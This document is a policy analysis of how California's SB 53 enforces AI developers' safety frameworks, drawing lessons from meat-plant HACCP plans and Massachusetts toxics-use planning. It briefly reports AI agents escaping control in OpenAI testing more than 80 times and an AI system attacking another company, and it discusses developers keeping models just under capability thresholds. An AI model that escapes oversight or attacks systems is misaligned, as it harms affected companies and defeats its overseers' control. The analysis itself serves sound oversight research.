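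An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The company said it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the incident. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta is asking for binding orders, restitution, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations and $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The fine per violation is far below SB 53's maximum, but the surrender of profits could cost OpenAI much more. Bonta may have chosen the older laws partly for these remedies and partly because SB 53 has no general ban on dangerous testing.

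### Who can enforce a framework, and with what evidence

Only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's penalties, and Gallagher points out that no independent body settles disputes over a framework before a company releases a model. In November, four advocacy groups tried to get around these limits by suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies for court orders under the Unfair Competition Law (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). Private plaintiffs under that law generally have to show that they lost money or property, which may be hard for people whose complaint is that a company exposed them to risk.

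Other states can also apply pressure. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition of 15 states that wants OpenAI to account for the July incident. California also has an earlier agreement with the company. Bonta obtained concessions when OpenAI restructured in 2025, including a promise that "safety will be prioritized", according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). As summarized there, the promise is vaguer than the disputed clauses of the Preparedness Framework.

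To prove a breach in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, the state would want evidence from inside OpenAI:

- drafts and messages that show what the authors of the clause meant
- records of when staff noticed the ambiguity, since OpenAI wrote only that it had "recently realized" it
- the results of the proxy tests for autonomy and the advice of the company's Safety Advisory Group
- figures on how heavily staff used the model

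The state can subpoena such records, and whistleblowers can tell it that the records exist. But Bonta complains that OpenAI responded to his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Even so, OpenAI told his office during the investigation that it had lost control of AI agents in testing more than 80 times, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

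### How a court might read the unclear clause

No court appears to have interpreted a safety framework under SB 53, so lawyers would have to argue from related areas of law. In contract law, California courts resolve an uncertainty against the party that caused it if other methods of interpretation fail. A framework is not a contract, but the reasoning fits because OpenAI alone chose the words. SB 53 instructs courts to construe it liberally, which also favours the state.

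OpenAI could respond that courts usually read laws that impose penalties narrowly, so that people have fair warning of what they may be punished for. This argument is weaker when the defendant wrote the rule and could have rewritten it at any time, but it would still have some force if OpenAI's staff had consistently followed the narrower reading.

Administrative law has a closer parallel. US federal courts sometimes defer to an agency's interpretation of its own unclear regulation. Critics argued that this encouraged agencies to write vague rules and decide later what they meant. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court limited such deference to cases where the rule is genuinely ambiguous and the interpretation reflects the agency's considered judgement, and ruled it out for after-the-fact rationalisations. A California court would not have to apply this test to a company, but it could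 similarly ask whether OpenAI held its narrower reading before it had a model that triggered the clause.

These arguments apply to ambiguous text. They would do little against a clause that explicitly gives the company discretion, because a court would have no ambiguity to resolve against the company that wrote it.

### What developers could learn from the disputes

OpenAI, which claimed ambiguity, received no known penalty under SB 53 in the ten months after the February accusation. It had promised in the system card that "clarity, specificity, and updated thinking" on internal deployment would be a core focus of future updates to the Preparedness Framework. According to Zhu, it had not published a new version by September 2026, seven months later. The clarification OpenAI described would weaken the duty as the critics read it, because it would add autonomy as a second condition. The accusation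 may therefore lead to a clause that is more specific but requires less.

A cautious developer might avoid both ambiguous and precise commitments. OpenAI faced its February accusation because it had tied a rating to a safeguard, and the simplest accusation against it, in September, concerned a promise to assign numbered tiers. Its lawyers could remove both risks by replacing these promises with wording that explicitly leaves the decisions to OpenAI. However, OpenAI could probably have avoided the September accusation with little effort by assigning the tiers and publishing them with each release.

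Bonta's lawsuit gives developers a different reason for caution. California sued after an AI system attacked another company, and based its case on OpenAI's conduct and public assurances. A developer trying to avoid a similar suit would gain more from secure testing and accurate public statements than from vaguer wording in its framework. If Bonta later sought a penalty for breach of a framework, companies would have a stronger reason to worry about each clause.

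## Food safety plans: evidence from HACCP

Less than a year ago, California gained the power to penalise AI developers for breaking their own frameworks. American meat and poultry plants have worked under a similar arrangement since 1998. Each plant writes its own food safety plan, and the government can stop production if the plant does not follow it. Federal auditors have compared these plans with the work on the factory floor, so they could check whether a plant kept up a safety practice after leaving it out of the enforceable plan. Outsiders can rarely do this at an AI company.

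### How a plan works

A HACCP plan for fresh pork sausage begins with a flow chart that runs from receiving the meat to shipping the packages. The plant then does a hazard analysis, asking at each step what could make the food unsafe and whether that is reasonably likely to happen. Grinding, for example, can leave metal fragments in the meat. If the plant judges a hazard likely, it chooses a critical control point, a step at which it can prevent the hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. The table follows the US Department of Agriculture's (USDA) model plan, as reproduced in the USDA Office of Inspector General's *Implementation of the Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point System* (2000).

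| Element | What the plan says about metal in the sausage |
|---|---|
| Critical control point | Grinding and blending, with magnets on the line |
| Critical limit | No metal particle larger than 1/32 of an inch |
| Monitoring | Maintenance staff check the magnets every two hours |
| Verification | Quality staff run a sample seeded with metal past the magnets twice a shift |
| Corrective action | Hold the affected meat, repair the magnets, and run the meat past magnets and a metal detector before shipping |
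| Records | A log of magnet checks and a log of corrective actions |

These are specific commitments. An inspector who found a four-hour gap in the magnet log would have found a breach.

The model plan also lists bacteria in leftover sausage meat as a possible hazard but marks them as not reasonably likely, because the plant throws the leftovers away or cooks them. That step then needs no control point. A plant can therefore reduce its enforceable duties by judging a hazard unlikely.

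Bacteria are harder to monitor than metal, because tests for them are expensive and the results may come too late. *The Economic Implications of Using HACCP as a Food Safety Regulatory Standard* (Unnevehr and Jensen, 1998) explains that HACCP avoids this problem by replacing pathogen tests with easy measurements, such as temperature. This works only if the temperature limit controls the bacteria. Plants therefore have to validate their limits, which means having scientific evidence that a process kept within them produces safe food.

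### What the firm writes and what the regulator fixes

USDA's 1996 rule let plants decide most of the content of their HACCP plans. Coglianese and Lazer write that the agency published guides with examples of hazards and responses, but firms did not have to follow them or get their plans approved. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates seafood and juice similarly, with one important difference for juice.

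| Rule | What the firm writes | What the regulator fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Meat and poultry (USDA, 1996) | Its hazard analysis, control points, limits, monitoring and corrective actions | The elements a plan must have, written sanitation procedures, *E. coli* tests in slaughter plants, and limits on how often *Salmonella* may turn up in raw products |
| Seafood (FDA, 1995) | The same, if it finds a hazard that is reasonably likely | The elements of a plan, and sanitation standards |
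| Juice (FDA, 2001) | The same | The elements of a plan, sanitation standards, and a treatment that destroys at least 99.999% of the most resistant relevant microbe |

With a few exceptions, a juice processor's plan must include a treatment that achieves the required reduction in bacteria, even if the processor considers bacteria unlikely. The processor can choose heat, ultraviolet light or another method. Seafood firms have more room for judgement. *Was It Something I Ate?* (Alberini, Lichtenberg and colleagues, 2005) reports that about 30% of the seafood plants that inspectors visited each year did not need a plan.

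USDA originally wanted to set more of the requirements itself. Its 1995 proposal would have required every slaughter plant to treat carcasses against microbes, chill them within set times and test daily for *Salmonella*. The Consumer Federation of America's *The Promise and Problems of HACCP*, a review by an advocacy group, says that meat companies opposed these requirements as "command and control" and that USDA dropped them. Consumer groups asked the agency to review each plan before a plant used it, but USDA refused, arguing that plants should be responsible for their own plans.

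### What auditors found in the plans

In 1999 the USDA Office of Inspector General examined 57 plans at 15 plants and found at least one incomplete plan at 14 of them. The auditors deliberately chose the plants and included some with known problems, so the result is weak evidence of how common bad plans were nationally. But it does show how weak a plan could be without inspectors objecting. One plant had written 20 plans, eight of which listed no control points because the plant had concluded that no significant hazard was likely. One of the eight covered pork sausage, for which USDA's model lists six control points. The plant had failed two rounds of *Salmonella* tests before passing a third. The inspector in charge told the auditors that she had no problem with the plans, and other inspectors there thought they had no authority to question them.

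Plants also set very different limits for similar work. One beef plant required the surface of the meat to be no warmer than 45°F before cutting, while another allowed 55°F. The second plant explained in its documents that it could achieve 55°F and had not found excessive bacterial growth in tests at that temperature. Seven of the 15 plants had no scientific data on file to support some of their limits. Poultry plants with similar processes, however, had similar maximum temperatures. The auditors learned that USDA had set specific requirements for poultry but had never finished its limits for raw beef and pork.

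Some of the wording had the kind of vagueness that critics of AI frameworks complain about. One plant described its corrective actions for 24 of its 27 control points in generic language from the federal regulations, such as "Identify and eliminate the cause of the deviation." An inspector would struggle to show that a plant had failed to do this, but could easily check whether it had followed the model plan's instruction to run the meat through a metal detector. Anthropic similarly copied SB 53's rule on amendments into its compliance document. However, a plant might copy the regulations because it lacks expertise. Industry officials told the auditors that scientific support for a plan was difficult and expensive to obtain, particularly for small plants.

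Inspectors did not make up for the weak plans. *Meat and Poultry* (2002), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, describes reviews that USDA carried out in three of its districts. At about 91% of the plants reviewed, inspectors had not recorded that the plan fell short of a basic requirement, for example by lacking evidence to support its hazard analysis. The report adds that inspectors had recorded no HACCP violations at 55% of all plants in 2001, a figure that surprised USDA officials. USDA did not expect inspectors to judge whether a plan was scientifically sound, because they lacked the training, and it had carried out in-depth reviews at only about 1% of plants.

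Seafood plans had similar problems. Alberini and colleagues cite a GAO report in which between 16% and 23% of plans were inadequate in a sample of 97 inspection records. The FDA found no plan where the rule required one in 22% of its 1999 inspections.

Plans improved when experts read them. In 2005 the USDA Office of Inspector General audited 15 very small plants, found fewer deficiencies than in its earlier audit, and partly credited USDA's new reviews of the science behind the plans. The two audits covered different kinds of plant, so the comparison is rough.

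Plans still had serious omissions. The Consumer Federation of America lists several outbreaks in which the plant had decided that the pathogen responsible was not a likely hazard. In the best-known case, chicken from Foster Farms made 634 people ill in 29 states. The plants involved had classed *Salmonella* as not reasonably likely to occur, although USDA found it in nearly a quarter of the samples it took there during the investigation.

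### Moving hazards out of the plan

Inspectors mainly checked the controls that a plant declared in its plan. A plant could therefore keep using a control but avoid most of the scrutiny by moving it to a "prerequisite programme", such as general quality control or good manufacturing practices.

The clearest example is a plant that had its own HACCP programme before the law required one. The USDA Office of Inspector General found that this plant cut its critical control points from six to one after the rule took effect. It kept controlling the other five points, but USDA no longer oversaw them. Another plant deleted metal detection from its plan but kept checking its products for metal. The auditors generally saw plants monitoring many more points than their plans declared.

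GAO's *Meat and Poultry* (1999) provides more direct evidence of a motive. One manager told GAO that his plant had moved several control points from its plan to its quality control programme because inspectors were finding too many violations. Another kept temperature checks out of the plan to avoid the paperwork. Of the 28 plans that GAO could study in detail, 13 listed a particular hazard as unlikely because of good manufacturing practices. Managers at 12 of the 32 plants GAO visited said they controlled at least one hazard outside the plan.

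It is well documented that plants moved controls out of their plans, and one manager admitted doing it because of enforcement. Beyond that admission, the evidence for a deliberate strategy is mostly what inspectors believed. Some told the Inspector General's auditors that plants kept the number of control points low to limit USDA's involvement, make a shutdown harder to justify and keep damaging information from becoming public. The Consumer Federation of America states as fact that plants limited oversight on purpose, but in that passage it cites only the same audit. Nobody has measured how many plants acted to limit oversight.

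Plants can also have good food-safety reasons to keep some controls out of a HACCP plan. According to GAO, USDA's scientific advisory committee held that HACCP needs a foundation of other programmes, which firms often manage separately. Industry representatives argued that bacteria are unlikely to grow in a plant that reliably keeps its products cold, so that hazard does not belong in the plan. Labelling every routine check as critical may also distract staff from the few that matter most. The Inspector General's office measured plants against USDA's model plans, which were optional, so a plant with fewer control points than the model had not necessarily left out anything it needed.

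These reasons do not fully explain why a plant would reduce six control points to one just after the rule took effect. The plant evidently still thought the other five controls worth running, but listing them now exposed it to inspectors. It kept its practices and withdrew the commitments, as one would expect if legal exposure made firms promise less. The damage to food safety may have been small while the controls continued. But inspectors could not easily tell whether they did, and controls outside a plan sometimes did not exist. One plant justified the lack of a control point for storing perishable products by citing operating procedures that it had not yet written.

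USDA tried to close this gap in January 1998, the month the largest plants had to start using their plans. It announced that a plan must be self-contained and could not rely on good manufacturing practices to control a likely hazard. The announcement had limited effect at first. By the time of GAO's review, USDA had told plants to reassess only one of the 13 plans that broke this requirement. The agency later clarified that its inspectors could see all records bearing on a product's safety, including those kept outside the plan.

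Some plants also avoided learning things they would have to report. The USDA Office of Inspector General found that plants had to notify USDA only when tests confirmed a specific pathogen that made the product unlawful to sell. Plants that found generic *Listeria*, a warning sign, often did not test the finished product for the dangerous species. Coglianese and Lazer's argument about planning predicts this, since a follow-up test could cost the plant a great deal and mainly benefit the public.

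### Did the plans make food safer?

Alberini and colleagues studied 14,255 inspections at 4,443 American seafood plants, from the start of the FDA's programme in December 1997 to June 2002. They estimated how likely each plant was to be inspected at a given time, then tested whether plants that were more likely to be inspected were also more likely to comply. The threat of inspection was associated with better compliance, but the effect was statistically significant only for ordinary sanitation standards, not for HACCP. Compliance with HACCP did not lead to better compliance with the sanitation standards, although the FDA had expected the two to reinforce each other.

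Poorly targeted inspections may be part of the reason. Other things being equal, inspectors took 10% longer to return to a plant after a HACCP violation than after a clean inspection, and 16% longer if the plant had failed to write a required plan.

The share of seafood inspections that found a HACCP violation fell from almost 54% in 1998 to 41% in 2001. Some of this decline was probably progress, but the study measured compliance, not illness, and firms can improve compliance either by working more carefully or by writing plans that are easier to follow. AI regulators will face the same problem if they count breaches of frameworks without also tracking what the companies promised.

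For meat and poultry, Ollinger and Moore (2009), in *The Interplay of Regulation and Marketing Incentives in Providing Food Safety*, used a measure closer to public health, the share of product samples that tested positive for *Salmonella*. They attributed about a third of the reduction in positive samples to process regulations and about two-thirds to management decisions, such as investing in equipment. Regulation accounted for at least half of process control in about a quarter of plants, and for all of it in some.

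The plans account for less than the full third, because the process regulations in the study also covered sanitation tasks. However, the government's limits on *Salmonella*, which the study did not examine separately, may have prompted some of the management decisions. The results suggest that the rules helped, but they cannot show how much a written plan achieves without a pathogen standard.

National illness figures are even harder to interpret. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention partly credited the meat and poultry rule for a fall in infections from *Salmonella*, *Listeria* and two other bacteria between 1996 and 2001. But this period began two years before the first plants had to use their plans. The Consumer Federation of America acknowledges that egg producers, farmers and shops were also changing their practices at the time. After 2001, infection rates for most of the major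 pathogens stayed flat or rose.

Meat companies had other reasons to improve. In 1994, after an outbreak from undercooked hamburgers killed four children, USDA banned the sale of ground beef contaminated with the *E. coli* strain O157:H7. Large customers were also demanding safer meat, and Unnevehr and Jensen cite several studies in which food producers adopted HACCP to satisfy the firms they sold to. Between 1996 and 2000, the industry made about $570 million in long-term investments to comply with the HACCP rule and another $360 million that the rule did not require.

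According to the Consumer Federation of America, a survey of poultry plants in 2014 found that 73% tested whole carcasses for *Salmonella*, but only 4% tested parts such as wings and breasts. USDA had set a *Salmonella* standard for whole carcasses but not for parts. Every plant was supposed to have a HACCP plan. The comparison does not prove that the standard caused the testing, but it suggests that requiring a plan did not by itself lead firms to test for the pathogen.

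USDA's own retrospective, Connolly's *Reflecting on 25 Years of PR/HACCP*, also emphasises testing, calling the microbial testing programmes a major component of the 1996 rule's success. One weakness of such tests is that plants know when to expect them. In 2012 USDA warned its inspectors that some plants might be using more antimicrobial treatment during official sampling and then returning to their usual practice.

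### The Supreme Beef ruling

A court case soon weakened the link between plans and pathogen standards. Under the 1996 rule, a plant failed a round of tests if more than five of 53 samples tested positive for *Salmonella*, and USDA treated three failures in a row as proof that the plant's HACCP plan was inadequate. Supreme Beef Processors, a Texas beef-grinding company, failed three rounds between June 1998 and September 1999, including one in which 47% of samples tested positive. When USDA moved to withdraw its inspectors, which would have closed the plant, the company sued.

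The company won, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2001. The law allowed USDA to act against meat that had become unsafe because of insanitary conditions in the plant. According to the Consumer Federation of America's summary of the ruling, the *Salmonella* had probably arrived in beef that the company bought from slaughterhouses, so the tests did not show that anything was wrong with the plant. After the ruling, USDA could no longer close a plant merely for failing the *Salmonella* standard, though the court did not strike down the standard itself.

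USDA then used failed tests as a reason to investigate. It sent teams to search a plant's plan and records for problems, gave the plant time to correct them and tested again. A plant could fail repeatedly and stay open. Plants were slow to correct problems even before the agency adopted this procedure in 2002. GAO found that plants that failed two consecutive rounds of tests took an average of 20 months after the first failure to pass a third round.

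The ruling made the quality of each plan more important. As long as USDA could close a plant for producing contaminated meat, the plant gained little by writing an undemanding plan. After the ruling, failed tests were no longer enough to close a plant. The agency needed evidence of poor conditions or a deficient plan, which was harder to find if the plant had declared few hazards.

### What carries over to AI

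California starts in roughly the position USDA was in after Supreme Beef. SB 53 sets no risk limit that models must meet, so an Attorney General using it to challenge a developer's safety practices depends heavily on what the developer wrote in its framework. California also has no equivalent of the roughly 7,500 federal inspectors who oversaw about 5,000 meat and poultry plants in 2002. If weak plans survived regular inspections in those plants, weak frameworks could easily survive at AI companies without inspectors.

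The HACCP record also suggests that a safety plan is more likely to shrink than to fill up with vague words such as "appropriate". The plants' most revealing edits removed whole control points, and the wording that remained might have looked precise. The nearest equivalent in AI is a company that keeps a safeguard in its voluntary policy but leaves it out of its compliance document. Anthropic and OpenAI both maintain these two kinds of document, but their voluntary policies are public and California can penalise misleading statements about them, whereas the plants' quality programmes were internal.

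The incentives also differ. A meat plant cannot legally operate without federal inspection, so suspending inspection threatens its whole business, whereas SB 53's $1 million fine does not pose that threat to a large developer. USDA usually let suspended plants reopen quickly while they fixed the problem. The manager who spoke to GAO complained about frequent violation notices, which carry no fine. Such notices can therefore be enough to make a company promise less, but no official in California is issuing them to AI developers.

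The comparison is weakest on measurement. Two inspectors with thermometers will agree on whether beef is at 45°F or 55°F, and scientists can test how fast bacteria grow at each temperature. AI developers choose their own tests of dangerous capabilities, and nobody has established how scores on those tests relate to the chance of a catastrophe. When Foster Farms claimed that *Salmonella* was unlikely, USDA could take samples and show otherwise. A regulator who doubted a developer's claim that its model posed little catastrophic risk would have no comparable way to check. The regulator would also find it harder to tell whether the developer had left a hazard out of its framework to avoid enforcement or because it thought the hazard was remote.

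## Toxic chemical plans: evidence from Massachusetts and other states

Meat plants had to follow the safety plans they wrote. Massachusetts also requires factories to write plans, for using fewer toxic chemicals, but it cannot punish them for failing to carry out those plans. If fear of enforcement makes companies promise less, these factories had less reason than the meat plants to hold back. Their record is a useful contrast with SB 53 rather than a direct precedent for it. It gives some idea of how good plans are when nobody enforces their promises, and of whether requiring plans reduces risk by itself.

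### How the Massachusetts cycle works

The Toxics Use Reduction Act (TURA) of 1989 covers facilities in certain industries that have at least ten employees and use more than a threshold amount of a listed chemical. The list had 1,422 substances in 2008, though facilities reported using only 147 of them. Massey (2011), in *Program assessment at the 20 year mark*, describes the cycle that each facility repeats:

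1. Every year, the facility reports to the state how much of each chemical it uses, and pays a fee.
2. Every two years, it writes a plan. It looks for ways to use less of each chemical, consults its employees and works out what each option would cost or save.
3. A planner whom the state has trained and certified then certifies the plan. Some planners may work only for one facility, while others serve many.
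4. The facility sends the state a summary of the plan.

The law recognises six techniques, such as substituting a safer chemical, redesigning the product and maintaining equipment better. A chimney filter would not normally count, because it captures pollution without reducing the use of the chemical. In one case Massey describes, workers who handled drums of caustic solution suggested using a bulk tank instead. The company installed the tank in 2007. This automated the process and, each year, removed the need to handle at least 2,500 drums and saved $70,000 in raw materials.

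The Massachusetts Office of Technical Assistance visits factories to advise companies, and the Toxics Use Reduction Institute, at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, trains planners, funds research and runs a laboratory. Any business in the state can use these services.

Facilities began reporting their chemical use for 1990. *Regulatory and Practical Issues in the Promotion of Toxics Use Reduction* (Geiser, Berlin and colleagues, 1994) gives July 1, 1994 as the date from which facilities had to submit plan summaries. The law also set a goal of halving the state's toxic waste between 1987 and 1997, but the goal applied to industry as a whole, so no single factory could violate it.

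### A duty to plan but not to act

Anyone can look up a facility's chemical use in a public database, which Massey calls unique to Massachusetts. But the company keeps the full plan and sends the state only a summary. It must analyse the finances of its options but need not adopt any of them.

| | Toxics plans (TURA) | Meat and poultry plans (HACCP) | AI frameworks (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the firm carry out its plan? | No | Yes | Yes |
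| Who routinely sees the full plan? | The firm and its certified planner | Federal inspectors | The public, apart from redactions |
| What can happen if the firm ignores the plan? | Nothing, if it keeps planning and reporting | The government can stop production | California can seek up to $1 million per violation |

A factory can therefore list an ambitious option in its plan without legal risk. It can also write a careless plan at little risk, since few outsiders will read it. TURA relies on managers who look for savings to find some and act on them.

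Poor plans in Massachusetts are therefore useful evidence. Fear of enforcement can hardly explain thin plans there, so lack of effort, lack of expertise or doubt that planning is worthwhile are more likely causes. The same problems could make an AI developer's framework thin, whether or not a state can enforce it.

### What the factories planned and did

Some of the plans were thin. According to Massey's summary, Campbell and Levenstein (2001) found in interviews that planners ranged from "active" ones, who led changes in their facilities, to "resistant" ones, who did not promote real reductions. The two researchers attributed the programme's limited success to large differences in companies' effort and to the state's failure to set clear standards for a good plan. Certification did not solve the problem, at least without such standards. A certified planner can confirm that a plan exists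 and covers the required steps, but needs an agreed measure of quality to reject a weak one.

O'Rourke and Lee (2004), whom Massey also cites, feared that the programme would plateau once every company willing to innovate had done so, while the others kept submitting plans without acting on them. As a remedy, they wanted the state to use its data to compare companies and identify the laggards, and the public to press those companies to improve.

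The programme sponsored its own evaluation, which Becker and Geiser completed in 1997. They concluded that it had reduced the use of toxic substances and given companies opportunities to save money. In their survey, 67% of respondents reported cost savings from toxics projects and 66% reported better health and safety for workers. They recommended that the state focus its help on companies that had made less progress. By Massey's account, the state did little of this over the following decade.

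For the twentieth anniversary, the consulting firm Abt Associates surveyed all 561 facilities that had filed reports for 2006, and 196 (35%) replied. Abt also received answers from 36 planners who worked for several facilities, and interviewed 18 respondents by telephone. The replies were anonymous, but the companies were describing their own efforts. Massey also works for the institute that commissioned the survey and helps run the programme.

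Among the facilities that replied, 77 said they had made capital investments between 2000 and 2006 as a result of toxics projects. They described 125 investments, nearly half of them in production equipment. Three quarters cost less than $100,000 and a third less than $10,000. Even if none of the facilities that ignored the survey had invested anything, the 77 would still be 14% of the total. So a substantial minority of companies spent money on projects that no law required. These figures do not measure what share of their planned projects the companies completed.

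Only 41% of facilities now reported financial savings, compared with 67% of respondents in 1997. Massey thinks companies had already picked the "low-hanging fruit". The answers about planning fit that explanation. Seventy percent of respondents said they always or usually found new options when they wrote their first plan, and most found the exercise less useful with each repetition. Later plans still helped in some cases because technology had improved. For example, some factories that could not replace their cleaning solvents with water-based products in the mid-1990s were able to buy sealed cleaning machines a few years later. AI technology changes much faster, so developers might keep learning from repeated planning for longer.

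Facilities said that the main obstacles to projects were technical problems (62%), cost (55%), worries about product quality (49%) and customers' requirements (45%). Only 9% said their managers gave the projects low priority, compared with 28% of the planners who worked for several facilities. These planners' clients may have been less committed than the average facility that responded, but companies may also be reluctant to admit that their managers were not interested.

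In 2006 the legislature responded to the declining value of repeated plans. Under some circumstances, a facility can now plan how to save energy, water or other resources instead of how to use fewer toxic chemicals. It can also replace the standard plan with an environmental management system, a general set of procedures for managing a business's environmental impact, or add toxics planning to a system it already has. These options may suit a factory that has run out of ideas for using fewer chemicals, but they also let a factory that never tried very hard move on to a different subject.

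The same amendments made the law stricter for the most dangerous chemicals. The state can designate up to ten "higher hazard substances" a year, and companies that use at least 1,000 pounds of one must report, plan and pay. It had designated four by February 2010. The legislature gave companies more freedom over the content of their plans while extending the law to more companies that use small amounts of dangerous chemicals.

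### Bennear's comparison of states

Massachusetts facilities covered by the law throughout 1990 to 2005 cut their use of toxic chemicals by 40% and their on-site releases by 91%, after adjusting for changes in production. These figures don't isolate the law's effect, because releases were also falling nationally. Other regulations were tightening, and the federal Toxics Release Inventory had required large factories nationwide to publish their releases since the late 1980s.

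Fourteen states adopted planning requirements for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. In *Are management-based regulations effective?* (2007), the economist Lori Bennear used the states that did not require plans as a comparison. She followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants over time and compared how much their releases changed with and without a requirement. Comparing changes was important because plants in different states started from very different levels. In the 1990s, the average reported release was about 23,000 pounds in Massachusetts and 166,000 pounds elsewhere.

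Bennear also had to account for other differences between the states. For example, a state whose residents care strongly about the environment might pass a planning law and also put pressure on polluters in other ways. She therefore controlled for residents' environmental preferences, other regulations, the characteristics of plants and their owners, and changes over time that affected all plants. She examined how many pounds of chemicals each plant released, how many chemicals it reported, and whether it took steps to reduce pollution at the source.

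Plants that had to plan cut their releases more than other plants did and were more likely to reduce pollution at the source. Stavins and Miller wrote in *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, the final report on the grant that funded the research, that these plants reduced releases "by 30% more" than the others. That could mean that their cut was 1.3 times as large, or that their releases ended up 30% below where they would otherwise have been. If other plants cut their releases by 20%, the first reading would imply a cut of 26% and the second a cut of 44%.

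This is the best evidence that mandatory planning can change what companies do, not just what they write. But Bennear could not assign the laws to states at random, and her controls would miss any difference she could not measure, such as a governor who was already pressing local factories to clean up.

According to Stavins and Miller, in addition to requiring plans, the 14 states made companies file public reports on their progress, and four states required companies to disclose each year the amounts of toxic chemicals their plants used. The 30% is therefore the effect of planning and progress reports together. Stavins and Miller argue that the reports are part of how these laws work, because a company can use them to compare itself with others in its industry.

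The Massachusetts survey suggests that planning produces most of its savings early, so an effect measured in a programme's first years may not continue at the same rate. Developers wrote their first frameworks for SB 53 within the past year, so any early improvement could also be larger than the long-run one.

### When a chemical drops out of the reports

Bennear measured pollution by the amounts plants reported, which can fall faster than the pollution itself. Most facilities covered by TURA had to report on a chemical only if they used more than 10,000 pounds of it in a year, so a plant that cut its use to just below that threshold could stop reporting the chemical while still releasing it.

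| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical A | Uses 30,000 lb, releases 3,000 lb | Uses 30,000 lb, releases 3,000 lb | None |
| Chemical B | Uses 11,000 lb, releases 1,100 lb | Uses 9,900 lb, releases 990 lb | Down 10% |
| Real releases | 4,100 lb | 3,990 lb | Down 2.7% |
| Reported releases | 4,100 lb | 3,000 lb | Down 27% |

The factory has made a small cut in its use of chemical B, which the law was meant to encourage. But the cut brings B under the threshold, so all 990 pounds disappear from the reports. Without doing anything dishonest, the factory appears to have improved ten times as much as it has.

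Bennear investigated how often this happened in Massachusetts. She published an early version under her former name, Lori Snyder, in *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004), the proceedings of a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) workshop. Between 1990 and 1999, facilities stopped reporting a chemical 3,758 times. Facilities answered the state form's optional question about the reason in about a third of these cases. Two thirds of those who answered said they still used the chemical but in amounts below the threshold. Fewer than 5% said they had eliminated it without a substitute.

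She then estimated the reasons for the facilities that had not answered. Those closest to the threshold were the most likely to drop below it, as expected if companies were trying to get under it. But they were also more likely to fall below it by accident, so the pattern does not prove that companies intended to avoid reporting.

Nobody knows how much these facilities released after they stopped reporting, so Bennear tried three assumptions:

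- If they released nothing, on-site releases in Massachusetts fell by 76% between 1990 and 1999. People who simply add up the reports make this assumption.
- If their releases kept shrinking at the average rate for plants that still reported, the fall was 68%.
- If they went on releasing the last amount they had reported, the fall was 43%.

So pollution fell considerably even in the worst case, but the reports may have greatly exaggerated the decline. In the published version, *What do we really know?* (2008), Bennear concluded that the reporting thresholds could account for at most 40% of the reported decline. When she counted only the facilities that had explicitly said they were below the threshold, the missing releases explained at most 15% to 17%.

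The worst case is plausible, however. In 287 instances, a facility dropped below the threshold and later resumed reporting the same chemical. When it resumed, it released on average 796 pounds more than in its last report before the gap. These facilities had clearly not cut their releases permanently, though they may differ from the ones that stayed below the threshold.

The thresholds distorted comparisons between companies even more. Bennear sorted facilities into four groups by their reported releases, then added her highest estimate of the missing amounts. This moved up to 45% of the facilities to a different group, including two thirds of those in the cleanest group. Anyone who used the reports to decide which companies to praise would often have chosen ones that had merely stopped reporting.

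Reports can also miss real improvements. One company told Massey's surveyors that it had replaced the solvent methylene chloride with a safer cleaner, but the change never appeared in its reports because it was already using less of the solvent than the reporting threshold.

The same problem could affect Bennear's comparison of states. A planning law gives companies an extra reason to drop below a threshold, since that may exempt them from planning for the chemical. Suppose plants without a planning law really cut their releases by 20%, while plants with one reported a 44% cut, leaving their releases 30% below the others'. If 15% of the reported cut were artificial, the real cut would be 37% and the difference would shrink to 22%. If 40% were artificial, the difference would be only 8%. This test is harsh because it assumes that plants in the other states reported accurately, even though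 the federal inventory also has thresholds. It suggests that the planning laws probably did reduce pollution, but perhaps by well under 30%.

Thresholds in AI frameworks have a similar weakness. A model that scores just below a capability threshold may be almost as dangerous as one just above it, but only the one above triggers stronger safeguards. A developer could make a small change that keeps a model under the threshold, then report that it had not reached the dangerous level. Publishing the model's score as well would show how little had changed.

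### The Brandeis study

Linda Bui, an economist at Brandeis University, studied a broader group of state programmes to prevent pollution. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* (Bui and Kapon, 2011) tracked 6,486 plants that reported to the federal inventory every year from 1988 to 2003. States had started their programmes at different times, so Bui and Kapon could check whether a plant's releases fell when its own state acted. They estimated that the programmes cut the average plant's annual releases by 11% to 15%.

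As a test, Bui and Kapon reran the analysis as if each programme had started a year earlier than it did. If releases had already been falling faster in those states, the false start date would have shown an effect too, but it showed none. They also included only chemicals whose reporting rules didn't change during the period. This removed some, but not all, of the distortion from thresholds, since a plant could report every year and still stop reporting one of its chemicals.

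Their estimate is at most half of Bennear's, but they did not separate states that required plans from states that did not. They sorted programmes by whether each offered technical assistance, educational outreach, grants or awards, and whether each charged filing fees or penalised companies for not reporting. The two estimates could differ because mandatory planning had a larger effect than the average programme, or because the studies covered different plants and years.

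Technical assistance, such as hotlines and visits by advisers, reduced releases by about 20% for chemicals that the federal Clean Air Act did not already regulate. Fees and penalties had no clear effect on releases of those chemicals. For all chemicals together, penalties for failing to report were associated with a 23% fall in reported releases, and filing fees with a rise of almost 22%.

A fee is unlikely to make factories pollute more. The earlier version, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* (Bui, 2011), suggested that fees changed what plants reported and not necessarily what they released. The fees required plants to send information to state officials, who might then look at it more closely. A plant that expected scrutiny had reason to overestimate its releases, because the state was more likely to penalise underreporting than overreporting.

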